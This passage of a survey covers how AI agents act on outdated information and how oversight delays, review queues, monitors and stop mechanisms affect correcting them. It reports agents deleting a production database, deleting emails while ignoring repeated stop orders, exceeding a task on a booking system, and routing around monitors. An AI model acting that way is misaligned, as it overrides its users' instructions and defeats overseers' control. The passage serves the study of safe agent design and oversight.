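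Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for gaps between checking and acting in 66 banking, chat, travel and office tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read, such as a calendar. A change between the two calls could do harm in those tasks, but the count doesn't measure how often such changes occur. Two of their defences achieved little. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of plans exposed to such changes from 55 to 53. A monitor that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions caught 14 percent of the exposed plans that the agent produced.

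Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. While the agent was planning, either the layout changed, a price or stock level changed, or a one-time code expired. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. They click on a position on the screen, where something else may have appeared. The other three select a button by its identity in the page's code, so they withstood the layout changes. They failed in the other nine cases, since finding the right button does not help if, for example, the price has risen. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the planning period, so failure rates would be lower in everyday use.

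Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured the problem in ordinary desktop tasks, without introducing changes to test the agent. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it takes effect, so the agent's own mistakes don't count. An observation is premature if the agent looks before the result of its last action is complete. Judging by changes on the screen, about 17 percent of steps were stale and about 10 percent followed a premature observation.

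Their remedy, NightWatch, adds a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that watches the screen while the main model reasons, much as a robot's fast model follows current images while a slower one plans. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has opened or whether the button the agent is about to press is still there. Depending on the answers, simple rules can

- interrupt the main model's reasoning when a dialog, an error or a new page appears,
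- void an action whose target has changed or disappeared, or
- wake the agent as soon as the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed pause.

The table shows results for 100 desktop tasks, each run three times. The alternative in the middle rows checks the screen around the target once before each click.

| Main model | Method | Stale actions | Premature observations | Tasks completed | Time outside reasoning |
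|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Fixed pauses | 17.4% | 9.6% | 66.3% | 197 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | One check before each click | 12.2% | 7.1% | 67.3% | 219 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | NightWatch | 8.3% | 2.6% | 68.0% | 133 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fixed pauses | 17.2% | 11.4% | 56.3% | 190 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | One check before each click | 13.2% | 9.2% | 58.7% | 166 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | NightWatch | 11.8% | 1.9% | 58.7% | 112 s |

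Stale actions probably became so much rarer here because observations were better timed. An agent that waits for the screen to settle before it looks will see fewer changes afterwards. Voiding cannot explain the drop, because NightWatch voided only about three actions per 100 tasks.

Voiding mattered more on 49 web tasks where the page keeps changing. Without it, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 percent. NightWatch completed 44.2 percent of these tasks with MiMo, compared with 39.5 percent for fixed pauses. But a separate set of runs with fixed pauses completed only 33.3 percent, so chance differences between runs are as large as the gain. NightWatch also cannot help when the screen changes faster than the main model can reason, because every action is out of date before it is ready.

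Jiang and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their defence monitors the page's content and layout while the agent plans, and cancels the action if either changes. One agent failed in every case without this defence and in none with it, over ten runs of each. A warning in the prompt had no measurable effect. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which a change can go undetected, compared with some 10 seconds of planning. However, a refreshed advertisement can also cause it to cancel a harmless click. The test counted unintended actions rather than finished tasks. Cancelling the entry of an expired code, for example, still leaves the user logged out.

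### The freshness ceiling

Some decisions, such as an order that ships the next morning, take effect hours or days after the agent makes them. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, derive a limit on how much fresh information can help in such cases.

Suppose somebody last verified a fact at time t_v, the agent decides at t_d, and the action takes place at t_a. The age of the fact when the agent acts is

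t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

The first part, Δ_fresh, is the age of the information at the time of the decision. The second, Δ_act, is the execution gap. If the fact has a constant change rate λ, the survival formula gives

P(fact still holds at t_a) = e^(−λ·Δ_fresh) · e^(−λ·Δ_act) ≤ e^(−λ·Δ_act)

because the first factor is never greater than 1. The right-hand side is the freshness ceiling. The agent reaches it by verifying the fact at the very moment of decision, and nothing it does before then can take it higher.

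Suppose the shop's agent chooses a supplier at 5 p.m. for an order that goes out at 9 a.m., and each supplier's offer changes at a rate of 0.02 per hour. If the agent relies on a price list that is four hours old, the offer has a 67 percent chance of still holding in the morning. Fetching a new list raises this to 73 percent, the highest chance possible with a 16-hour wait. To reach 95 percent, even with a new list, the order would have to go out within about 2.6 hours of the decision. If the choice depends on three such offers that change independently, the chance that all three still hold in the morning is at most 38 percent.

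The ceiling applies to the evidence, but a decision can still be right after some of its evidence has changed. The chosen supplier may still be the cheapest after a small price rise. An agent that expects changes can also choose an offer with a guaranteed price. The formula also treats every change as permanent, so it overestimates how much evidence is out of date when facts often change back.

### Sending later news to open decisions

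An agent can still correct a decision if relevant news appears during the execution gap and before the last moment to revise it. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 to choose a restaurant for 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that, from 19:50, work at a substation will cut power to the areas it supplies. The restaurant is in one of those areas, but the notice mentions only the substation, so a search for the restaurant's name would not find it.

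Their solution is a decision ledger, which stores each decision with the alternatives, the evidence, the time of the action and the deadline for revising it. The ledger can also hold background facts, such as which substation supplies which district, and watch conditions. When the model makes a decision, it writes these conditions as a list of three to eight events that would spoil the plan. A search program compares each news item with the open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best. At the deadline, if a decision has news attached, the model reads the entry with the news and keeps or changes the decision. Otherwise, the decision stands without another call to the model.

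The share of correct final decisions is

A = (1 − π) · K + π · (ρ · S + (1 − ρ) · L)

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand, and ρ is the chance that the decisive news reaches the decision it affects. For a decision that should change, S is the chance that the model changes it when the news arrives, and L is the chance that the model changes it without the news.

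Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. The table shows how the result depends on what the search program compares with the news. Misleading notices mention something in a decision's background facts that does not matter to the plan.

| Compared with the news | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, of 96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
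|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news delivered) | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Nothing (all news delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

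The first row follows from the design of the test. A model that gets no later news keeps every decision, and half of them are wrong. The paper presents this as confirmation of the freshness ceiling, but the test fixed how many decisions should change, so the result does not show whether real facts follow the exponential formula.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main difficulty was getting notices delivered. Once a decisive notice arrived, all the models changed their decisions in at least 90 percent of cases. The two weaker models also changed many decisions they should have kept, so they did best with watch conditions, which brought in few misleading notices.

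Most of the remaining errors concerned time. To isolate them, the researchers gave the models exactly the news related to each decision. When the disruption would end before the planned activity began, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan. When it would start only after the activity, Ministral abandoned every plan and Qwen abandoned 69 percent. Claude kept all of them. There were only 16 decisions of each kind, but the errors resemble those of agents that read the date correctly and then ignore it.

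Ordinary code can do part of this comparison. In another test with 75 decisions, a filter removed notices about disruptions that would start after the activity had ended. Qwen's score rose from 85 to 92 percent, although this gain could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99 percent with or without the filter. In all these tests, the news was short, invented for the test but always accurate within it. A working ledger would also have to handle false reports, since a convincing one could make an agent abandon a good plan.

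### Waiting for slow tools

An agent that starts a slow operation can do damage by checking the result too early, as the later hours of the AWS outage showed. An automatic system put new virtual computers into service before their network settings had arrived. The machines were healthy, but their health checks failed and then passed again, so capacity kept dropping out and coming back. This extra work slowed the checks further. Engineers stopped the cycle by switching off the automatic response. AWS also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic over many machines) can remove, which serves the same purpose as a lower gain.

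The simplest method is polling, which means checking at regular intervals. If an operation takes a time T and the agent checks at intervals I, it makes about T/I checks and notices the end about I/2 late. Let c be the cost of a check, expressed as the number of seconds of delay that would be equally bad. The total cost is then about

c · T/I + I/2

which is smallest at I = √(2cT). For an operation of 40 seconds and a check that costs as much as 5 seconds of delay, the best interval is 20 seconds and the total cost is about 20. An agent that knew when the operation would end could check once, for a cost of 5.

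She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested whether language models can learn such durations. They simulated three operations on a cluster of servers, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The model chose how long to sleep before each check and learned only whether the operation had finished. Before the next round, it received a summary of the last one, with the number of checks and the total time. The researchers scored each round as

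number of checks · e^(delay in noticing / duration of the operation)

where lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over the 12 rounds. GPT-5.1 chose good waits from the start. Qwen3-Next always slept for 60 seconds, which was nearly always long enough, and its scores were competitive.

The scoring favors long waits. A single check scores better than two perfectly timed checks, which score 2, unless it is late by more than 69 percent of the operation's duration. The models also had instructions to start with a cautious wait and shorten it, so the experiment shows that they can adjust a wait from feedback, but not that they would think to do so themselves. A real operation can also fail or hang, so an agent needs a limit on how long it will wait.

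An agent doesn't have to estimate how long a process will take if something can signal when it ends. NightWatch provides this signal for processes shown on a screen. In one task, it woke the agent 1.1 seconds after an installation finished.

### Checking at the moment of writing

Better timing shortens the gap between check and use, but the system that carries out the action can close it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to do this in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The tests covered 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. In most trials, a second program changed something just before the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, such as withdrawing its approval, while others were harmless, such as adding an entry for auditors.

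The table shows the results when the second program always acted at the worst moment. An operation counts as safely completed if the intended result is in place at the end, even if the second program produced it.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safely completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
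| Write only if nothing at all has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if stated conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The second row shows no benefit only because the timing of the changes was forced. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2 percent of writes were unsafe with a second check, compared with up to 66 percent without one. An agent that cannot change the system it writes to should therefore check again as late as possible before writing.

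A record's version number goes up whenever the record changes, so checking it before each write blocks every write based on an old reading, including many that would have been safe. The harness has to track the number. When the models supplied it themselves, 4.9 percent of writes were unsafe, because some models gave a number they had not been shown, and it sometimes matched the new version. Phi-4-mini misreported the number in 44 percent of its proposals.

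Stated conditions let harmless changes pass, but they protect only against dangers someone anticipated. Zheng and colleagues tested five further hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. In one, a file gained a new reference elsewhere in the database just before the agent deleted the file. Checking for references as part of the write prevented the deletion if the new reference was already complete, but not if another program was adding it at the same moment. Requiring both programs to obtain a lock first prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

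The condition may also be in a different system from the record. Lilienthal and Hong handled this by merging two tools into one that reads and acts in a single call. In their chat tasks, this cut the average gap between reading and acting from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds. The merged tool acts before the model can think about what the tool has read, so the method suits only conditions that can be stated in advance.

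An agent whose write is blocked also needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models tried them again. The models retried in 48 percent of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 27 percent when they saw the current record, to 5 percent when the message also said that a condition had failed, and to 2 percent when it named the condition.

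### Locks, leases and agents that share work

A version check on the record an agent is writing misses changes to other things the agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that logs which documents each agent requests and rejects a write if any of them has since changed. For example, if one agent switches a project to a different database system, the server rejects another agent's instructions for the old one, and that agent has to read the new description and start again. But agents also rely on text already in their context. In Khan's main test, the log of a single step captured only 26 percent of what the agent used. Keeping the log for the whole session helped, but Khan still puts the true coverage below 70 percent.

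A lock avoids rejected work by making other agents wait. In the database tests, the agent held it only for the final check and write. Holding it while a model reasons is far less efficient. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *CoAgent* when they ran pairs of agents on ten tasks with conflicting steps. Agents read widely before they act, so each soon held a lock that the other needed. These deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per run, and the agents finished only 4 percent faster than if they had worked one after the other. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that locks removed stale reads in every test, but the system did this by silently dropping the conflicting operations.

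A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that crashes cannot block the others forever. But an agent that reasons for longer than its lease lasts may still write after another agent has taken over, so the system must also check that the lease is current at the moment of writing. A longer lease is less likely to expire while the agent is reasoning and needs fewer renewals, but it makes the other agents wait longer after a crash.

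Lyu and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, in which agents work freely and an agent restarts if something it read has changed. This approach was 7 percent slower than having agents work in turn and used 83 percent more tokens, because each restart discards minutes of reasoning. With no coordination, only 13 percent of runs ended correctly.

Their own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and lets that agent decide what to repair. In one test, the first agent was replacing a faulty software version on three services while the second made a trial copy of one of them. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair and copied it. After a notification, it changed the version in its copy and kept everything else. The whole job took 33 seconds, compared with 53 with locks and 64 with a restart. Over all ten tasks, CoAgent was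 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 15 percent more tokens.

The weakness is that the model has to judge each notification correctly. In 5 of 100 runs it misjudged whether the change mattered, and those runs produced wrong results. CoAgent doesn't rely on the model's judgement when actions take effect in the wrong order. Each tool prepares a way to undo its action before carrying it out, so the system can reverse such actions and put them in the right order. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent earlier in the agreed order has finished.

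## When oversight comes too late to correct

Holding back irreversible actions, as CoAgent does, works only if the system recognises them in advance. Otherwise someone has to correct the mistake afterwards, and may not do so in time.

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the shop's agent prices a $40 kettle at $4. Customers start ordering at once. The shop can cancel an order until it ships, and the warehouse ships the day's orders at 5 p.m., so the owner has three hours to catch the mistake and cancel the orders.

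### Four parts and a deadline

Oversight delay is the sum of four times:

oversight delay = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect

A correction succeeds if this sum is shorter than the time from the mistake until nobody can undo the harm. For the kettle, it might look like this:

| Part | In the shop | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sales report with unusual figures reaches the owner | 60 min |
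| Understand | The owner finds the wrong price and the affected orders | 25 min |
| Decide | The owner chooses to cancel the orders | 30 min |
| Take effect | The website and the warehouse process the change | 5 min |

The total is two hours, which leaves an hour to spare. If the agent had made the mistake at 3:30 p.m., the same response would have come half an hour after the orders shipped. An immediate alarm, but not a faster website, would have saved those orders.

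According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. If any of these is missing, the correction never happens. For example, an employee who spots the wrong price at 2:05 and quickly understands the problem still can't stop the resulting orders without the authority to cancel them.

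*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies report a similar sum, adding the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. It cites a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. About nine-tenths of the 168-minute delay therefore came after a person had started looking, and an instantaneous monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

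Some harm is complete before anyone can respond. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this a speed mismatch, meaning that the harm happens faster than a person can understand and react. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found that in 60 of 695 reported incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. The agent was acting largely on its own in 54 of those 60 incidents, but in only 242 of the full 695. Because these figures cover only reported incidents, they don't show how often such failures occur.

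How much a long delay matters depends on how the harm develops. The next three models each describe one pattern in its simplest form, and a real fault may combine them.

### Harm that adds up

Suppose harm accumulates at a constant rate c, and somebody can repair each piece of it at a fixed cost. After an oversight delay τ, the cost of the repair is

H = c · τ

If customers order 15 kettles an hour and each cancellation costs the shop $6 in staff time and vouchers, c is $90 per hour. A two-hour delay before correction costs $180, and a four-hour delay costs $360. Each minute cut from any part of the delay saves $1.50, and even a very late correction is worth making. Bank fraud can follow this pattern. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks sometimes discover fraud only after the transaction, but still in time to reverse it.

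The model assumes that each repair takes the same amount of work however late it is. That assumption is doubtful when later work builds on the mistake. If developers discover late that a coding agent has been working against them, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that they trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every version of the software, and hold it until they have checked it again. If they also have to check whether any two contributions affect each other, 20 contributions give 190 pairs and 40 give 780. Doubling the delay would then roughly quadruple the work.

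### Steps that nobody can reverse

Now suppose a faulty agent takes irreversible steps at a constant average rate ν, each independent of the last. The probability P that nothing irreversible has happened yet then falls in the same way as the survival probability of a fact:

P = e^(−ντ)

An agent that sends a wrong email or payment once every two hours on average has a ν of 0.5 per hour.

| Oversight delay | Chance that nothing irreversible has happened |
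|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | 25% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

To have a 95 percent chance of a full recovery, the overseer must respond within about a twentieth of the average time between irreversible steps. The overseer has much less time when many agents share a fault. If 20 copies of this agent have the same fault, the first irreversible step comes 20 times as soon on average, and the overseer has about 18 seconds to respond.

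Checking irreversible steps before they happen lowers ν without requiring anyone to respond faster. If a check reliably stops nine out of ten of the agent's wrong emails and payments, the overseer has about an hour to deal with the fault instead of six minutes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that an agent's code pass a review before anyone can use it, because shutting down the agent after its code has reached a product cannot prevent the harm.

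An agent has to ask for approval before it makes a payment, sends a message or changes a record. A request made afterwards "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools, but only 6 clearly showed where such checks are placed and only 2 a means of recovery. Developers may have controls that they do not describe publicly.

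The model's weakest assumption is that irreversible steps occur at a constant rate. If an agent spends an hour drafting a message and then sends it, a reviewer has an hour to intervene before it is sent and no time afterwards. The rate also includes only steps that somebody recognises as irreversible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system could do. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent could not restore the stranger's place.

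### Errors that outgrow the correction

Some errors grow while the overseer is still responding. Suppose an error x grows at a rate a in proportion to its size, and the strongest available correction reduces it by at most U per unit of time:

x′(t) = a · x(t) − U

The error shrinks only if the correction exceeds the growth, which requires x to be below U/a. But an error of size x₀ when the overseer observes it will have grown to x₀ · e^(aτ) by the time the correction takes effect. The correction therefore works only if

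x₀ < (U/a) · e^(−aτ)

Each doubling time of delay halves the largest error that the overseer can still correct.

In the earlier example, the overload on the shop's servers doubles every four minutes. If new servers can absorb at most an extra 100 requests per second with each minute that passes, U/a is about 577 requests per second.

| Delay from observation to correction | Largest overload that the shop can still correct |
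|---|---|
| None | 577 requests per second |
| 4 minutes | 289 |
| 8 minutes | 144 |
| 12 minutes | 72 |
| 16 minutes | 36 |

With a delay of eight minutes, an overload of 100 grows to 400 before the correction starts. It is then growing by 69 per minute, but the new servers absorb 100 per minute, so it disappears about seven minutes later. An overload of 150 grows to 600 and is then growing by 104 per minute, which is more than the new servers absorb, so the shop never catches up. Buying servers twice as fast would double every figure in the table, but that would only make up for four more minutes of delay.

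The earlier limit of about 1.44 doubling times applied to proportional correction of unlimited strength. Here the correction's strength is limited, so even a perfect prediction would not help. The model assumes that the growth rate is steady and that the correction starts at full strength. A real overload stops growing when the shop has no more customers to add, though the servers may crash long before then.

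Halving a one-hour oversight delay would halve the shop's repair bill for the kettles and raise the chance of avoiding an irreversible email or payment from 61 to 78 percent. The largest correctable overload would rise about 180-fold, but only from 0.02 to 3 requests per second. No plausible improvement in human review would contain the overload, so the shop needs a response that starts within minutes.

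### How review queues create delay

A reviewer who needs six minutes per item may still take hours to reach it. Suppose items arrive at random, and one reviewer handles them in order. If review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured per hour. The table shows the result for a capacity of 10 reviews an hour.

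| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average number of items waiting or in review | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The reviewer can clear a backlog only with the capacity left over after handling new arrivals. If the reviewer can handle 10 items an hour and 20 extra items arrive at once, clearing them takes about 20 hours at 9 arrivals an hour, and about 200 hours at 9.9. Some items also take much longer than average. At 9 arrivals an hour, one item in 20 takes more than three hours.

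In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the minimum condition for serious review is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If 9.9 items arrive every hour and each needs six minutes of review, the work takes 59.4 minutes of every hour. This meets the condition, but each item still takes 10 hours from arrival to completion. An organisation that needs prompt corrections has to leave its reviewers idle for part of the day.

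Under pressure, reviewers may spend less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

More careful review, by contrast, adds delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts, and counts the longer wait for everyone else among the drawbacks of each check. Near full capacity, this added delay is large. If the shop's reviewer spent just 30 seconds longer on each item, capacity would fall from 10 to 9.23 reviews an hour. With 9 arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to completed review would rise from 1 hour to 4 hours and 20 minutes.

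Frequent checks on agents can also overload reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Short runs help people notice mistakes early. But an agent that takes one step a minute and stops after every ten creates six reviews an hour, so two such agents create twelve, which is too many for one reviewer.

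An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 30 tasks an hour, that is 11.8 and 8.9 reviews an hour, and only the first load would overwhelm a single reviewer. One likely reason for such a difference is that some systems better signal which of their answers are doubtful.

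A serious incident can fill the human review queue all at once. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50 after automated filtering. If an incident left 5,000 records for people to review, they would need 100 weeks at that pace. Reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency, but agents that kept misbehaving in the meantime would add more flags. The filter normally keeps the queue short, but a person may never see a problem that it wrongly discards.

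*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long approvals wait. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A second reviewer would cut the average time at 9.9 arrivals an hour from 10 hours to about 8 minutes, because the two would have plenty of spare capacity.

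Reviewing urgent items first takes fewer resources. If one item in ten concerns an irreversible step, and the reviewer interrupts other work for it, these items are finished within 7 minutes on average, even when 9.9 items of all kinds arrive each hour. The rest wait longer, and the agent or its harness has to identify the urgent items correctly.

### Corrections for a state that has passed

A late correction can do harm because the overseer wrote it for a state that no longer exists. Suppose the owner sees the kettle's new price and sends the order "undo the last step". If the order arrives three steps later, the agent may undo a different step from the one the owner meant.

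| Step | The agent's action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the kettle's price from $40 to $4 |
| 2 | Updates the delivery times on the website |
| 3 | Answers a customer's question |
| 4 | Takes the kettle off sale because of the unusual number of orders |

The agent follows the owner's order and undoes step 4, which puts the kettle back on sale for $4. The order was right when the owner wrote it, but by the time it arrives, undoing step 4 removes the only safeguard and leaves the mistake in place.

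"Undo step 1" would have been better because it names the action. It could still go wrong if the agent had meanwhile corrected the price to $45 after the supplier raised its prices, since undoing step 1 would restore the old price of $40. The safest instruction includes its condition, as in "If the price is still $4, set it to $40." This works like the conditional database writes described earlier. If the condition fails, the agent should change nothing and send the owner the current price.

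How long an order remains valid depends on what it refers to. "The last step" refers to a different step as soon as the agent acts again, perhaps within seconds, while a price may stay the same for weeks. Orders that state a final value are safer than orders that state a change. If two managers both see a refund budget of $1,000 and each orders the agent to halve it, the budget falls to $250, but if each orders the agent to set it to $500, it ends at $500 as they intended.

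Even an order to stop can arrive at a bad moment. Suppose the agent is moving the shop from an old server to a new one. The owner sends the order while the old server is still running, but by the time it arrives, the agent has switched that server off and not yet started the new one. Stopping there leaves the shop offline. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes a simple stop, such as the button on an escalator, from the sequenced shutdown of a process plant, where the steps must happen in order. An agent that must first reach a safe stopping point takes longer to stop, which adds to the last part of the oversight delay.

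The rules that overseers set in advance can become outdated too. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes to a system with the time an organisation needs to assess each change and adapt its safeguards. If a company gives its agents a new tool every two weeks and needs six weeks to assess each one, its safeguards are always about three tools behind. This lag need not be dangerous, because existing restrictions may cover the new tools. The company can also wait to introduce each tool until it has finished the assessment.

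A correction that comes too late for one action may still be in time for the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which changes single decisions before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads people to retrain or redesign the system. If the owner doesn't discover the problem with the kettles until the next morning, the orders will have shipped, but the owner can still forbid the agent to cut any price by more than 20 percent without approval.

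### Should a person or a machine stop the agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people must be able to assess an agent's actions while it is working, including for dangers that no rule mentions. Agents are useful because they choose their own steps, but this also means nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. Reviewing the final result does not reliably reveal mistakes either, and some mistakes are irreversible.

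One objection to human oversight is that people do it badly. Mitchell and colleagues describe much of the evidence themselves. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention, and long use of automation weakens the skills that an overseer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident even as they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can also add mistakes.

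People may also fail to intervene when a danger is visible and easy to stop. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, passengers walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that these failures are a reason to design agents around the needs of their overseers. Their suggestions include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors to test reviewers' attention. They expect better explanations alone to achieve little, because a tired person may not read them critically. Several of these measures slow each review or take reviewers away from the queue, so an organisation also needs more reviewers or fewer items. They also propose running automated checks before human review and approving related actions in batches, which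 would reduce the load.

Opponents argue that the person is the weakest part of oversight and that software should stop the agent first. Their best argument is that software is faster. Manheim and Homewood compare fast AI systems to a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. An automatic limit avoids almost all the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. It is also unaffected by fatigue, and decisions don't queue up waiting for it.

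Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that built-in limits work for a fuel pump because engineers know all the relevant situations, which they can't for a general-purpose agent. Pistillo and colleagues add that monitors usually block only single actions, so the agent can look for another way to get the same result. People also lose practice when software handles the ordinary cases, but they still have to handle the rare and difficult ones, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

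A defender of automatic stops can reply that software does not have to understand a problem in order to pause. The choice has the same form as the earlier one between using and withholding a doubtful belief. If p is the chance that an alarm is justified, H the harm that a pause would prevent before a person could respond, and F the cost of a needless pause, the software should pause when

p > F / (F + H)

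Suppose a needless pause in kettle sales costs the shop $20. If the owner takes two hours to respond, H, the loss from waiting when the alarm is right, is $180, and the software should pause sales whenever an alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. If the owner responds within ten minutes, H is only $15, and the software should pause sales only when that chance exceeds 57 percent. Slow human oversight therefore strengthens the case for automatic stops, even when the alarms that trigger them are unreliable.

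The formula assumes that pausing is safe. Perez warns that suddenly stopping an escalator for no reason can injure the people on it, and in such cases F may exceed H. The pause must also stop the harm. Pausing the shop's agent would leave the kettle on sale at $4, so the software has to pause the sales.

Both sides argue mainly from earlier research, not from experiments that compare the two arrangements. The strongest objections to each concern different parts of the delay, since people are too slow to notice and respond to fast harm, and software is poor at understanding unfamiliar situations and deciding what to do about them. This favours an automatic pause wherever harm would happen faster than a person could respond and pausing is safe, with a person deciding what happens next. In the shop, the pause gives the owner as long as necessary to work out what caused the wrong price, but orders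 already placed will still ship at 5 p.m. unless the owner cancels them.

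## Stopping and reversing agents in practice

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, let an agent work on her email and directed it from her phone through a messaging app. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate its user's computer and accounts. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's account on his blog and describes a screenshot of the exchange.

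Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the agent's context. The compressed version no longer contained her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | Asks what is going on and what the agent is doing |
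| 6:01 PM | Tells it not to do that |
| 6:02 PM | Tells it to stop and not do anything |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, although an AI system wrote that summary.

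Two separate faults caused the damage. The first was that the approval rule existed only as text in the context, where compression could remove it. If the harness had blocked every deletion until Yue approved it, the rule would have held even if compression removed the text.

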